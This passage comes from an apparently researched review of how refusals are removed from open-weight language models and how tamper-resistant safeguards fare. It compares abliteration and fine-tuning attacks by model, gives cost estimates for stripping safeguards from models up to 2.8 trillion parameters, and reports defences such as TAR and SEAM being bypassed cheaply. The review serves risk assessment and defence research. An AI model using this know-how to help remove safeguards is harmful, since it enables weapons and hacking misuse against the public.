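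GLM-5.3 is a third case, and its dates don't depend on the person who edited it. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August and the startup was selling its altered version about three days later.

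It took three days for a commercial product to appear, so the editing itself may have taken less time. Z.ai's two weeks gave its partners a head start in finding flaws, but testing before release does not make the refusals last longer afterwards.

### What the edited model loses

An edited model can be worse than the original at tasks unrelated to refusal. A 2026 test compared the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with a popular edited copy that had about 216,000 downloads. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the original scored 84.4 per cent and the edited copy 83.8, a difference that could be noise.

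The loss was larger on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions whose popular answers are wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. When only the single best answer counted, the edited model got 47 fewer questions right, a drop of 5.8 points. Its score fell by 6.9 points under a second scoring method that allows for several true answers.

Arditi and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their own edited models. One possible reason is that correcting a popular belief is somewhat like refusing, since both mean not giving people what they seem to expect. The edit may also have made the model more agreeable in general. Neither explanation has been tested. The copy's publisher calls it a crude proof of concept, so careless editing may have caused some of the loss.

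Mathematics scores can fall much more. Young tested models on school mathematics before and after editing and found changes ranging from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 (from about 71 to 52 per cent), depending on the model and the tool. But two of the tools lowered scores by less than 0.3 points on average across three models, so editing doesn't have to cause a large loss.

People who download a ready-made copy usually can't tell which kind they have. The broken Ministral copies in the Microsoft comparison were also public downloads. Users would notice damage that severe, but might not notice if a copy repeated popular falsehoods slightly more often.

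### Models on which editing worked poorly

Some newer models still refuse many harmful requests after editing. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited an older and a newer model from each of four families and tested them on 972 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused, as judged by an automatic classifier. The "simpler edits" are three methods that remove one or a few directions, and the last column shows results for a newer method that doesn't rely on directions.

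| Model | Original | After simpler edits | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 77 | 4 to 47 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 90 | 14 to 74 | 40 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 88 | 45 to 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 89 | 40 to 90 | 0.6 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 83 | 4 to 34 | 13 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion | 84 | 42 to 68 | 11 |
| Mistral Small (2024), 22 billion | 56 | 4 to 33 | 5 |
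| Mistral Small 3.2, 24 billion | 74 | 4 to 29 | 4 |

The simpler edits worked poorly on Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1, and one of them left Gemma 4 refusing as often as before. The newer method worked well on both but left Qwen3.8 refusing 40 per cent of the requests. Neither Mistral model was hard to edit. Newer models are therefore not generally harder to edit, and which models are hard to edit depends on the method.

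Many of the differences may be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run. When Young repeated the runs on two smaller models, the results typically varied by about 9 points. Only the increase in Olmo 3.1's resistance to the simpler edits was clearly larger than this variation under all of his estimates.

A model's resistance to these edits can also be limited to one subject. After the simpler edits, Gemma 4's refusal rate was 49 points higher than Gemma 2's on requests for malicious code, but 7 points lower on the other harmful requests. A variant of one edit, adapted to the design of these models, lowered Gemma 4's refusal rate by a further 20 points and reduced its average ability by 21 points. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

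*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that the security company Alice edited six models with the automated tool, and that they then answered between 96 and 100 per cent of 110 dangerous requests. Orr, a co-founder of Alice, concludes that the strength of a model's original safety training seems to have no effect on its resistance to editing. Six successes don't establish that, and Young's results count against it as a general rule. Orr also doesn't say in the post how the company judged the answers or whether the models kept their other abilities.

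Young's figures probably overstate how well these models resist having their refusals removed. He allowed each method about 100 attempts per model and accepted only edits that barely changed how the model began its answers to harmless requests. Someone who wants a compliant model can make more attempts and accept more side effects.

Young also tested eight edited models that other people had put online, and four of them refused less often than his own best version of the same model. A public edited version of Qwen3.8 refused 1.4 per cent of the requests, compared with 14 per cent for his best. A public edited version of Olmo 3.1, the model that most clearly resisted the simpler edits, refused 0.7 per cent, and its average score on five tests of ability was within a point of the original's.

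## What a model can do once it no longer refuses

A model that no longer refuses can still give wrong answers, and the attack success rate doesn't measure whether its answers are correct. The harm that removing refusals makes possible depends on the model's ability as well as on whether it complies. Removal makes a model comply much more often but usually changes its knowledge little.

### How evaluators measure the gap

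Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, measure willingness and ability separately and multiply them. The safety gap is the difference that removal makes to the product:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without refusals − capability as released

Accuracy is the model's score on a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves. The software takes as the answer whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its first token. It doesn't use a written reply, because a refusal could hide what the model knows. Compliance is measured on a separate set of openly dangerous questions, 283 of them about biological weapons. A classifier judges whether the model answered or refused.

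The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for example, got 73 per cent of the biology questions right but answered almost none of the dangerous questions, so its effective capability, the product of the two rates, was 0. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, it answered 73 per cent of the dangerous questions and its accuracy on the biology questions stayed the same, so its effective capability rose to 0.53.

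The team multiplied two proxies because it knew of no test that pairs realistic weapons questions with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. So nobody checked whether the models answered the dangerous questions correctly. If models do worse on those questions than on the harmless ones, the product overstates what they can do. The product also counts lucky guesses, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right and score 0.25.

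### The gap by model size

The table shows the biology results from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* for two model families. The last three columns show the paper's accuracy figures multiplied by its compliance figures.

| Model | Accuracy, as released | Compliance, as released | Capability, as released | Capability, fine-tuned | Capability, directly edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 57% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
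| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 82% | 18% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.68 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 51% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.23 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 67% | 75% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75% | 43% | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 81% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
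| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 84% | 21% | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The paper concludes that the safety gap widens as models grow. The gap is wider for the largest model in each family than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen at every step. With fine-tuning, it falls from 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.49 for the 70-billion one, because the larger model already answered 18 per cent of the dangerous questions before anyone altered it. Capability after refusals are removed rises more steadily with size.

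A narrow gap between a model's results before and after its refusals are removed can mean that the model knows little, or that it had few refusals to remove. The two smallest Qwen models answered about three quarters of the dangerous questions as released, so removal could change little, and fine-tuning made the smallest one less compliant. Capability after removal is a better guide than the gap to what a misuser would get.

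Some of the rise with model size occurs because fine-tuning removed refusals more completely from the larger models. Compliance after fine-tuning was 58 per cent for the smallest Llama model and 80 per cent for the largest, although other teams have raised it well above 80 per cent in small models. The rise in knowledge is more informative. After adjusting for guessing, the smallest Llama model scored about 43 per cent on the biology questions and the largest about 80 per cent.

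Fine-tuning can also remove refusals by accident, even from a very large model. Fifty examples with only safe answers raised the 405-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with the dangerous biology questions from 3 to 60 per cent.

### Whether the answers get worse

A model's written answers can get worse even when its multiple-choice accuracy doesn't change. Dombrowski and her co-authors also gave each model 100 ordinary trivia questions and had a commercial language model rate the replies. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's rating from 93 to 70 per cent, while its score on the weapons-knowledge test stayed the same. That test requires only enough knowledge to choose a letter, so it doesn't measure how well the model can write the explanation a misuser would need. The largest Llama's rating fell less, from 97 to 92 per cent. Direct editing lowered the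 8-billion-parameter model's rating by one point, though careless edits by others have done much more harm.

Because nobody can safely mark dangerous answers, *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) instead used questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, where the right answers are known. The researchers trained models to refuse these questions, then bypassed the refusals and marked the replies. They found widespread evidence that attacks which bypass a model's refusals also make its answers less useful, a loss they named the jailbreak tax.

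The finding doesn't directly apply to refusal removal. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a long or strange prompt, which may distract the model from the task, while someone with an altered copy can ask a plain question. The careful removals described so far mostly preserved the model's test scores, so anyone estimating the risk from an open-weight model should assume that the model will keep most of its ability after an attacker removes its refusals.

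### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

An attacker might also try to make the model better at biology or hacking, as OpenAI did with both after removing the refusals from gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues compared the resulting model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

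In biology, most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and giving the model a web browser. On a test of written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused every question, while the altered model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. The model had less to gain on tests that rarely triggered refusals. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that weakness.

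The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Its lead over the other open-weight models was mostly small, and was clear only at troubleshooting experiments, where the unaltered gpt-oss was also ahead of them.

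The released model never refused in OpenAI's cyber tests, so removing refusals could not unlock any further hacking ability. Further training raised its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The models usually failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach.

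OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the altered model did not reach the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The company also argued that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, since another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

The comparison probably overstates the danger gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI's team did not give the rival models the same harmful training and so probably understated how dangerous they could become. However, the team used little training data, and an attacker with more might make gpt-oss more dangerous. The paper also acknowledges a drawback of measuring only the added risk, which is that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

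### What it costs to alter a large model

Open-weight models have grown much larger since those tests. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* in The Indian Express. Graham and Xu report in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the download is 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so compressing it much further would hurt quality.

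Most removal experiments have used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and published costs stop well short of the largest models.

| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware | Published cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 4 GB at 4 bits | one T4 or A100 | $0 to $0.50 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 35 GB at 4 bits | one A100 | under $2.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | under 80 GB as released | OpenAI's own systems | none |
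| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | about 405 GB at 8 bits | server with eight H100s | none |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB as released | at least 20 cards of 80 GB, just to hold the weights | none |

The 405-billion-parameter Llama is the largest model in the table whose refusals an outside team has measurably weakened. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that its standard software couldn't fine-tune the model, even on a server with eight H100s, so the team built a separate set-up with compressed weights and LoRA. They didn't manage to produce a good directly edited version. The paper doesn't give the running time or the cost.

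The rule of six operations per parameter and token gives a rough idea of the computing involved. With the same 2 million tokens assumed for the smaller models:

Llama, 405 billion: 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 5 × 10¹⁸ operations

Kimi K3: 6 × (2.8 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that, the Llama run would take about 3.4 GPU-hours and the Kimi run about 23. At a deliberately high $10 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $34 and $230. The Kimi figure overstates the computation needed, because K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. But linked machines waste some of their capacity, and the estimate assumes that everything works the first time.

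The computing required therefore grows roughly in proportion to the model's size, but the engineering gets harder in steps. A model that fits on one GPU needs little more than standard software. One that fills a server needs someone who can split the training across eight GPUs, and K3 needs several servers working together. Engineering time would probably cost far more than renting the GPUs, but no published study has measured that cost.

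Running the altered model would soon take more GPU time than making it. Keeping K3 loaded on 20 GPUs for one day takes 480 GPU-hours, about 20 times the estimate for removing its refusals. Most individuals therefore could not run it privately and would need a hosted service like the one that sells an altered GLM-5.3.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on 70 hacking tasks and in simulated corporate networks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the tasks as closed models released four months before it. In the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it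 matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimate covers hacking only, and AISI warns against applying it to other abilities. Figures for general ability are less firm. Casper and colleagues cited 6 to 12 months. In *On Kimi K3*, written when few people had access to the model, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed six months for K3, and at least four. He added that K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. In November 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was the most capable Chinese model but was behind the leading American ones.

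AISI and CAISI tested K3 together just before Moonshot released its weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it was easier to attack than a well-run company's. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average.

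Refusals made little difference to these results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again. K3 attempted all of the offensive work despite its safeguards. Removing the refusals would have added almost nothing, as with gpt-oss a year earlier.

K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, does refuse when someone asks openly for help with an attack. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model answered 0.3 per cent of direct requests about chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and up to 99.4 per cent once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The contrast with the K3 tests may come partly from a difference between the models and partly from the requests, since an exercise in a test network looks much like legitimate security work.

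A refusal may also come from a filter rather than from the model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small one-person study, tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, and from the released weights on another company's machines, without one. If a request fails only on Moonshot's service, the filter may have blocked it. But the audit also changed whether the model reasoned before answering, so a difference between the two set-ups doesn't prove that the filter caused it.

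Moonshot has tried to limit K3.1 Pro's ability to hack as well as its willingness. The company removed hacking-related material from the model's training, and reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without such limits. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, nobody has independently verified the figures, and K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor.

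A low price makes a lagging model more useful to an attacker. A full-length attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed, and V4-Pro did not get as far as GLM-5.2.

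AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. By its figures, they have four to seven months before an open-weight model can hack as well as today's best models, without a company's controls. AISI cautions that this estimate may not hold for the unusually large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

### The laboratory trial

Getting a correct answer from a model is only a small part of the work of making a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people at a laboratory bench. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet.

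For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), so the trial found no sign that the models helped novices finish the tasks.

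Other measures suggested some benefit. In the group with models, 69 per cent of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. More people in that group also completed each intermediate step, for 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the team added after seeing the data, estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

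Far fewer people finished than the team had planned for. The team had expected about 19 per cent to succeed without models and 40 per cent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models make no difference.

When the models failed, it was mostly because they lacked the ability or their users lacked the skill to use them well. On one task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not spot such mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements that text describes poorly.

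On biology tasks done entirely at a computer, novices gained much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The models gave no advantage on one test, which asked for long answers about virology.

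Hong and colleagues' trial provides little direct evidence about refusal removal. The companies' safety classifiers were off, but those are separate from the refusals in a model's weights. No group used an altered model, so the trial didn't measure what removal adds. The tasks were also ordinary laboratory techniques, which a safety-trained model would probably help with anyway. Still, most novices couldn't finish, even with fairly cooperative models from mid-2025 and a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Real attackers would have to obtain their own materials and equipment.

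The result is already becoming outdated. If open-weight models trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months in biology too, freely downloadable models had matched those used in the trial by about the summer of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings to estimate worst-case risk, because both the models and people's skill at using them are improving. The participants were also beginners, whereas a trained biologist could check a model's answers and discard the wrong ones.

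The trial also does not apply to misuse that needs no laboratory. A fraudster can send a persuasive letter as soon as the model has written it. In hacking, the model can carry out the attack itself, as K3 did when it completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack.

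## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

Since at least 2023, researchers have tried to build safeguards into a model's weights that survive further training by other people. The strongest published result comes from leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which left gaps in the model's knowledge that withstood roughly $200 worth of fine-tuning. This method does little to protect the model's refusals. Attempts to make refusals tamper-resistant have added little to the cost of removing them, or have failed when other researchers tested them.

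### What a defence adds to the bill

No safeguard in the weights can withstand unlimited effort, because someone with enough money could train a new model without it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore assume an attacker who won't spend a significant fraction of what pretraining cost. By default, they tested their defence against 500 steps of fine-tuning, where each step updates the weights once using one batch of examples.

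The number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard withstands can be converted into a dollar cost. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their own 6.9-billion-parameter models with up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two H200s. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200, or 2 cents a step. At that rate, 500 steps cost $10. Batch sizes differ between studies, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that withstanding hundreds of steps adds little to the cost of attacking a model of this size.

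Longer runs aren't much harder, either. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and expertise to run more. A defence is a substantial obstacle only if it also requires something the remover lacks, such as scarce data, or leaves them with a model that no longer works.

Larger models might be more expensive to attack. The cost of each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. If it stayed the same, a 10,000-step run on Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters, would cost about $80,000. The true figure would be lower, because K3 uses only part of its network for each token. A cost of $80,000 would stop a hobbyist, but probably not a well-funded criminal group.

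*TamperTest*, a testing framework, tracks a model's safety and general abilities throughout a fine-tuning attack. Most tests compare the model only before and after the attack, so they don't show when the safeguard failed. *TamperTest* combines its results into one number, the tamper resistance integral, so that researchers can compare models.

These safeguards also burden the developer, who needs extra computing and often ends up with a less capable model. A defence can be worthwhile even if it burdens the developer more than the person removing it, since the developer builds it once and it might deter many people. But one person who succeeds in removing it can supply everyone else with an altered copy.

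### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, is the method that Tamirisa and colleagues developed. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. Then, in each round of further training, the software simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run of 64 steps and measures how unsafe the attacked model has become. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage next time. The quantity it tries to make small is:

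λ₁ · (harm remaining after a simulated attack) + λ₂ · (loss of ordinary ability)

The two λs set how much each part counts. An exact calculation would trace how every change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take a lot of computation. TAR approximates this by treating the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights.

The results depended heavily on how the team measured harm. Rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions about dangerous subjects eventually blocked the simulated attacker for the whole run. Maximizing the attacker's training error, an obvious choice, worked less well because the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps, after which the simulated attacker recovered.

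The team tested TAR on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on weapons-related multiple-choice questions, where random guessing scores 25%. The last column shows how TAR affected the model's general knowledge before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other defence, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
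|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

Models protected with TAR still scored close to guessing after they were attacked, which no earlier method in the comparison achieved. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose customers can choose a rival model.

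For refusals, the benefit was much smaller. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered 63.9 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the same model with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer who used it would lose a good deal of quality, and the model would still answer most harmful requests after an attack.

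TAR also requires a lot of computing from the developer. Training the knowledge safeguards took 750 rounds. If each round ran one full 64-step attack, the total would be 48,000 simulated steps, almost 100 times as many as in the default test attack. The team used a more efficient way to sample attacks, so the real total may be lower. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate.

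A cheaper approach simulates one harmful step instead of 64. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, make this quantity small during safety training:

f(w) + λ · [h(w) − h(w′)]

Here w is the model's weights, and w′ is the weights after one simulated step of harmful training. The function f is the model's error on safe answers, and h is its error on harmful ones. The part in brackets is therefore how much the model would learn from one harmful step, and making it small slows harmful learning. Each training step takes three passes through the model, compared with one in ordinary training.

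Booster reduced the average harmfulness score by up to 20 per cent compared with an earlier defence, RepNoise, while the models learned their ordinary tasks about as well. In the tests, the attacker was a customer of a company that sells fine-tuning, who hid some harmful examples among ordinary ones. Someone with the weights can use as many harmful examples as they like and choose every training setting, so the result is weak evidence of how well Booster would protect open-weight models.

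A defence can also improve one aspect of safety more than another. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Marican and colleagues, 2026) combined Booster with Vaccine, a method that trains the model to stay safe when its internal activity shifts. After an attack, the combination produced the least harmful content, but Booster alone kept the most refusals, at 50 per cent. The combination needed about four passes per training step. With only ten test prompts and one run per method, the difference could easily be chance.

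### Scrambled knowledge and self-destructing models

Some defences try to make a model's dangerous knowledge unusable instead of simulating attacks on the model. RepNoise (Rosati et al., 2024) trains the model so that its internal activity looks like random noise when it processes harmful text. This should leave little for later fine-tuning to build on. Huang and colleagues warn in their Booster paper that RepNoise may not be enough, because harmful fine-tuning can sometimes reshape this activity.

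In the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a RepNoise model answered 74.5 per cent of harmful requests after the attacks, slightly more than the model with only ordinary refusal training. The comparison is imperfect because the RepNoise model was based on Llama 2 and the other on Llama 3.

Circuit breaking, a related method, changes the internal activity that harmful text produces so that it no longer resembles the original activity. After the attacks, the same Llama 3 model answered 84.8 per cent of harmful requests with circuit breaking, about 12 points more than with refusal training alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking also quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned a model on harmless Wikipedia text.

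*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced a defence called SEAM, which aims to leave the remover with a broken model. It works on gradients. A gradient shows how each weight would have to change to increase the model's error on a task, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If g is the gradient for harmful answers and k the gradient for ordinary tasks, a small step of harmful training changes the error on ordinary tasks by about:

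−η · |g| · |k| · cos θ

Here η is the step size, |g| and |k| are the lengths of the gradients, and θ is the angle between them. When the two gradients point in similar directions, cos θ is positive and harmful training also helps with ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model to make cos θ negative. If both lengths are 1, η is 0.01 and cos θ is −0.8, one step reduces the error on harmful answers by 0.010 and increases the error on ordinary tasks by 0.008. Over many steps, the model would lose its general abilities as it learned to comply.

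This is a more promising obstacle than a few hundred extra steps, because more computing doesn't obviously help an attacker overcome it. But the formula describes only small steps near the released weights, and the defence has to keep working throughout an attack.

### Defences against reinforcement learning

Most of these defences are designed to resist supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning doesn't specify how the model should reach a high score, so a simulated supervised attack is a poor guide to how it will change the model. When Feng and colleagues attacked protected models with reinforcement learning, RepNoise reduced the harmfulness score by only 2.7 per cent, and CTRAP, which is designed to make models collapse under harmful training, reduced it by 10.1 per cent.

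Their own defence, TokenBuncher, relies on the fact that group-based reinforcement learning learns only from differences between answers to the same request. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with almost no variation. The standard measure of variation is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over all the tokens the model might write next, and p is the probability of each. A simplified example is a model that either refuses or complies. If it refuses 95 per cent of the time, its entropy is about 0.2, and a third of groups of eight answers include at least one compliant answer that training can reward. If it refuses 99.99 per cent of the time, its entropy is about 0.001, and fewer than one group in a thousand includes a compliant answer.

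Simply reducing entropy on a fixed set of harmful requests didn't carry over to new requests. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence too, so that the model would explore a wide range of its own answers during training. They rewarded the model for low entropy.

TokenBuncher's second part adds noise to the probabilities of very unlikely tokens when the model processes a harmful request. The noise has almost no effect in normal use because these tokens hardly ever appear. Harmful training moves probability towards these tokens, which amplifies the noise and degrades the model's answers.

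Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, TokenBuncher reduced the harmfulness score by 52.4 per cent, while ordinary performance fell by only 0.3 per cent. Its developers also tried to defeat it by varying the training settings, the requests and the reward, and report that it still worked. These figures are much better than TAR's for refusals, but they come from the developers themselves.

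TokenBuncher's main limitation is that someone removing refusals can use another method. Supervised fine-tuning takes about as much GPU time as the attack TokenBuncher is designed to stop. For attacks that begin with it, the team proposes combining TokenBuncher with a defence such as SEAM. The protection then depends on how well that defence resists them.

Bait, a defence by Huang and colleagues, protects commercial reinforcement learning services. Before the customer scores the model's answers, the company running the service mixes in some openly harmful ones as bait. If the customer gives the bait higher scores, the company reverses the scores, so that training discourages the behaviour the customer wanted to reward.

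In their tests, the method identified harmful scoring with high accuracy and still let models learn harmless tasks. The team also designed an attack by a customer who knows about the bait. It let more harmful scoring escape detection but didn't defeat the defence.

Bait can't protect a downloaded model, because the person who holds the weights also runs the training. For an open-weight model, bait blocks the $20 service that Huang and colleagues used, but people can still rent GPUs for about the same price. Bait is more useful for closed models, whose weights never leave the company.

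### Tests that lowered the early claims

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several safeguards that their developers had described as durable, and cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues report that this study and another found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning attacks and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. RepNoise also failed against some attacks.

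TAR's developers had tried 26 attacks and acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning outside the simulated set worked better than others. A defence trained to resist a list of attacks may protect much less well against others, and someone trying to remove it needs only one attack that works. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode when the training continues.

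A 2026 study by Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two simple attacks that need little computing and no fine-tuning. The full paper reports that they raised attack success rates from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. A shorter abstract, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the upper figure as 97 per cent. The table shows the more effective attack's results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, given as ranges across three sets of harmful requests.

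| Safeguard | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

SEAM made the model refuse more reliably before the attack but gave it little extra protection afterwards. TAR did noticeably better, though its starting figure on one test set was 29 per cent, well above the "below 10 per cent" in the summary. The TAR figures are uncertain because the paper reports both 33 and 77 per cent for what appears to be the same attack on that test set.

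The study counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 attempts succeeded, which overstates what someone removing refusals would get from a single altered model. But ten well-chosen attempts achieved 85 per cent of the full result on average. The researchers trained their own versions of both defences, and the original teams might have produced stronger ones.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called ART, which simulates one of the two methods during safety training. Developers can add it to TAR or SEAM. ART lowered the attacks' success rates by 10 to 20 per cent, which means many would still succeed. The team also found that TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions, and concluded that safeguards remain vulnerable if they leave the underlying knowledge in place.

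These results mean that the number of fine-tuning steps a model withstands is a misleading measure of its overall security. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls resistance to fine-tuning an incomplete notion of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves have much cheaper options. Removing refusals costs only as much as the cheapest method that works, so raising the cost of one method to $200 adds no security if another costs 50 cents.

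### Never teaching the knowledge

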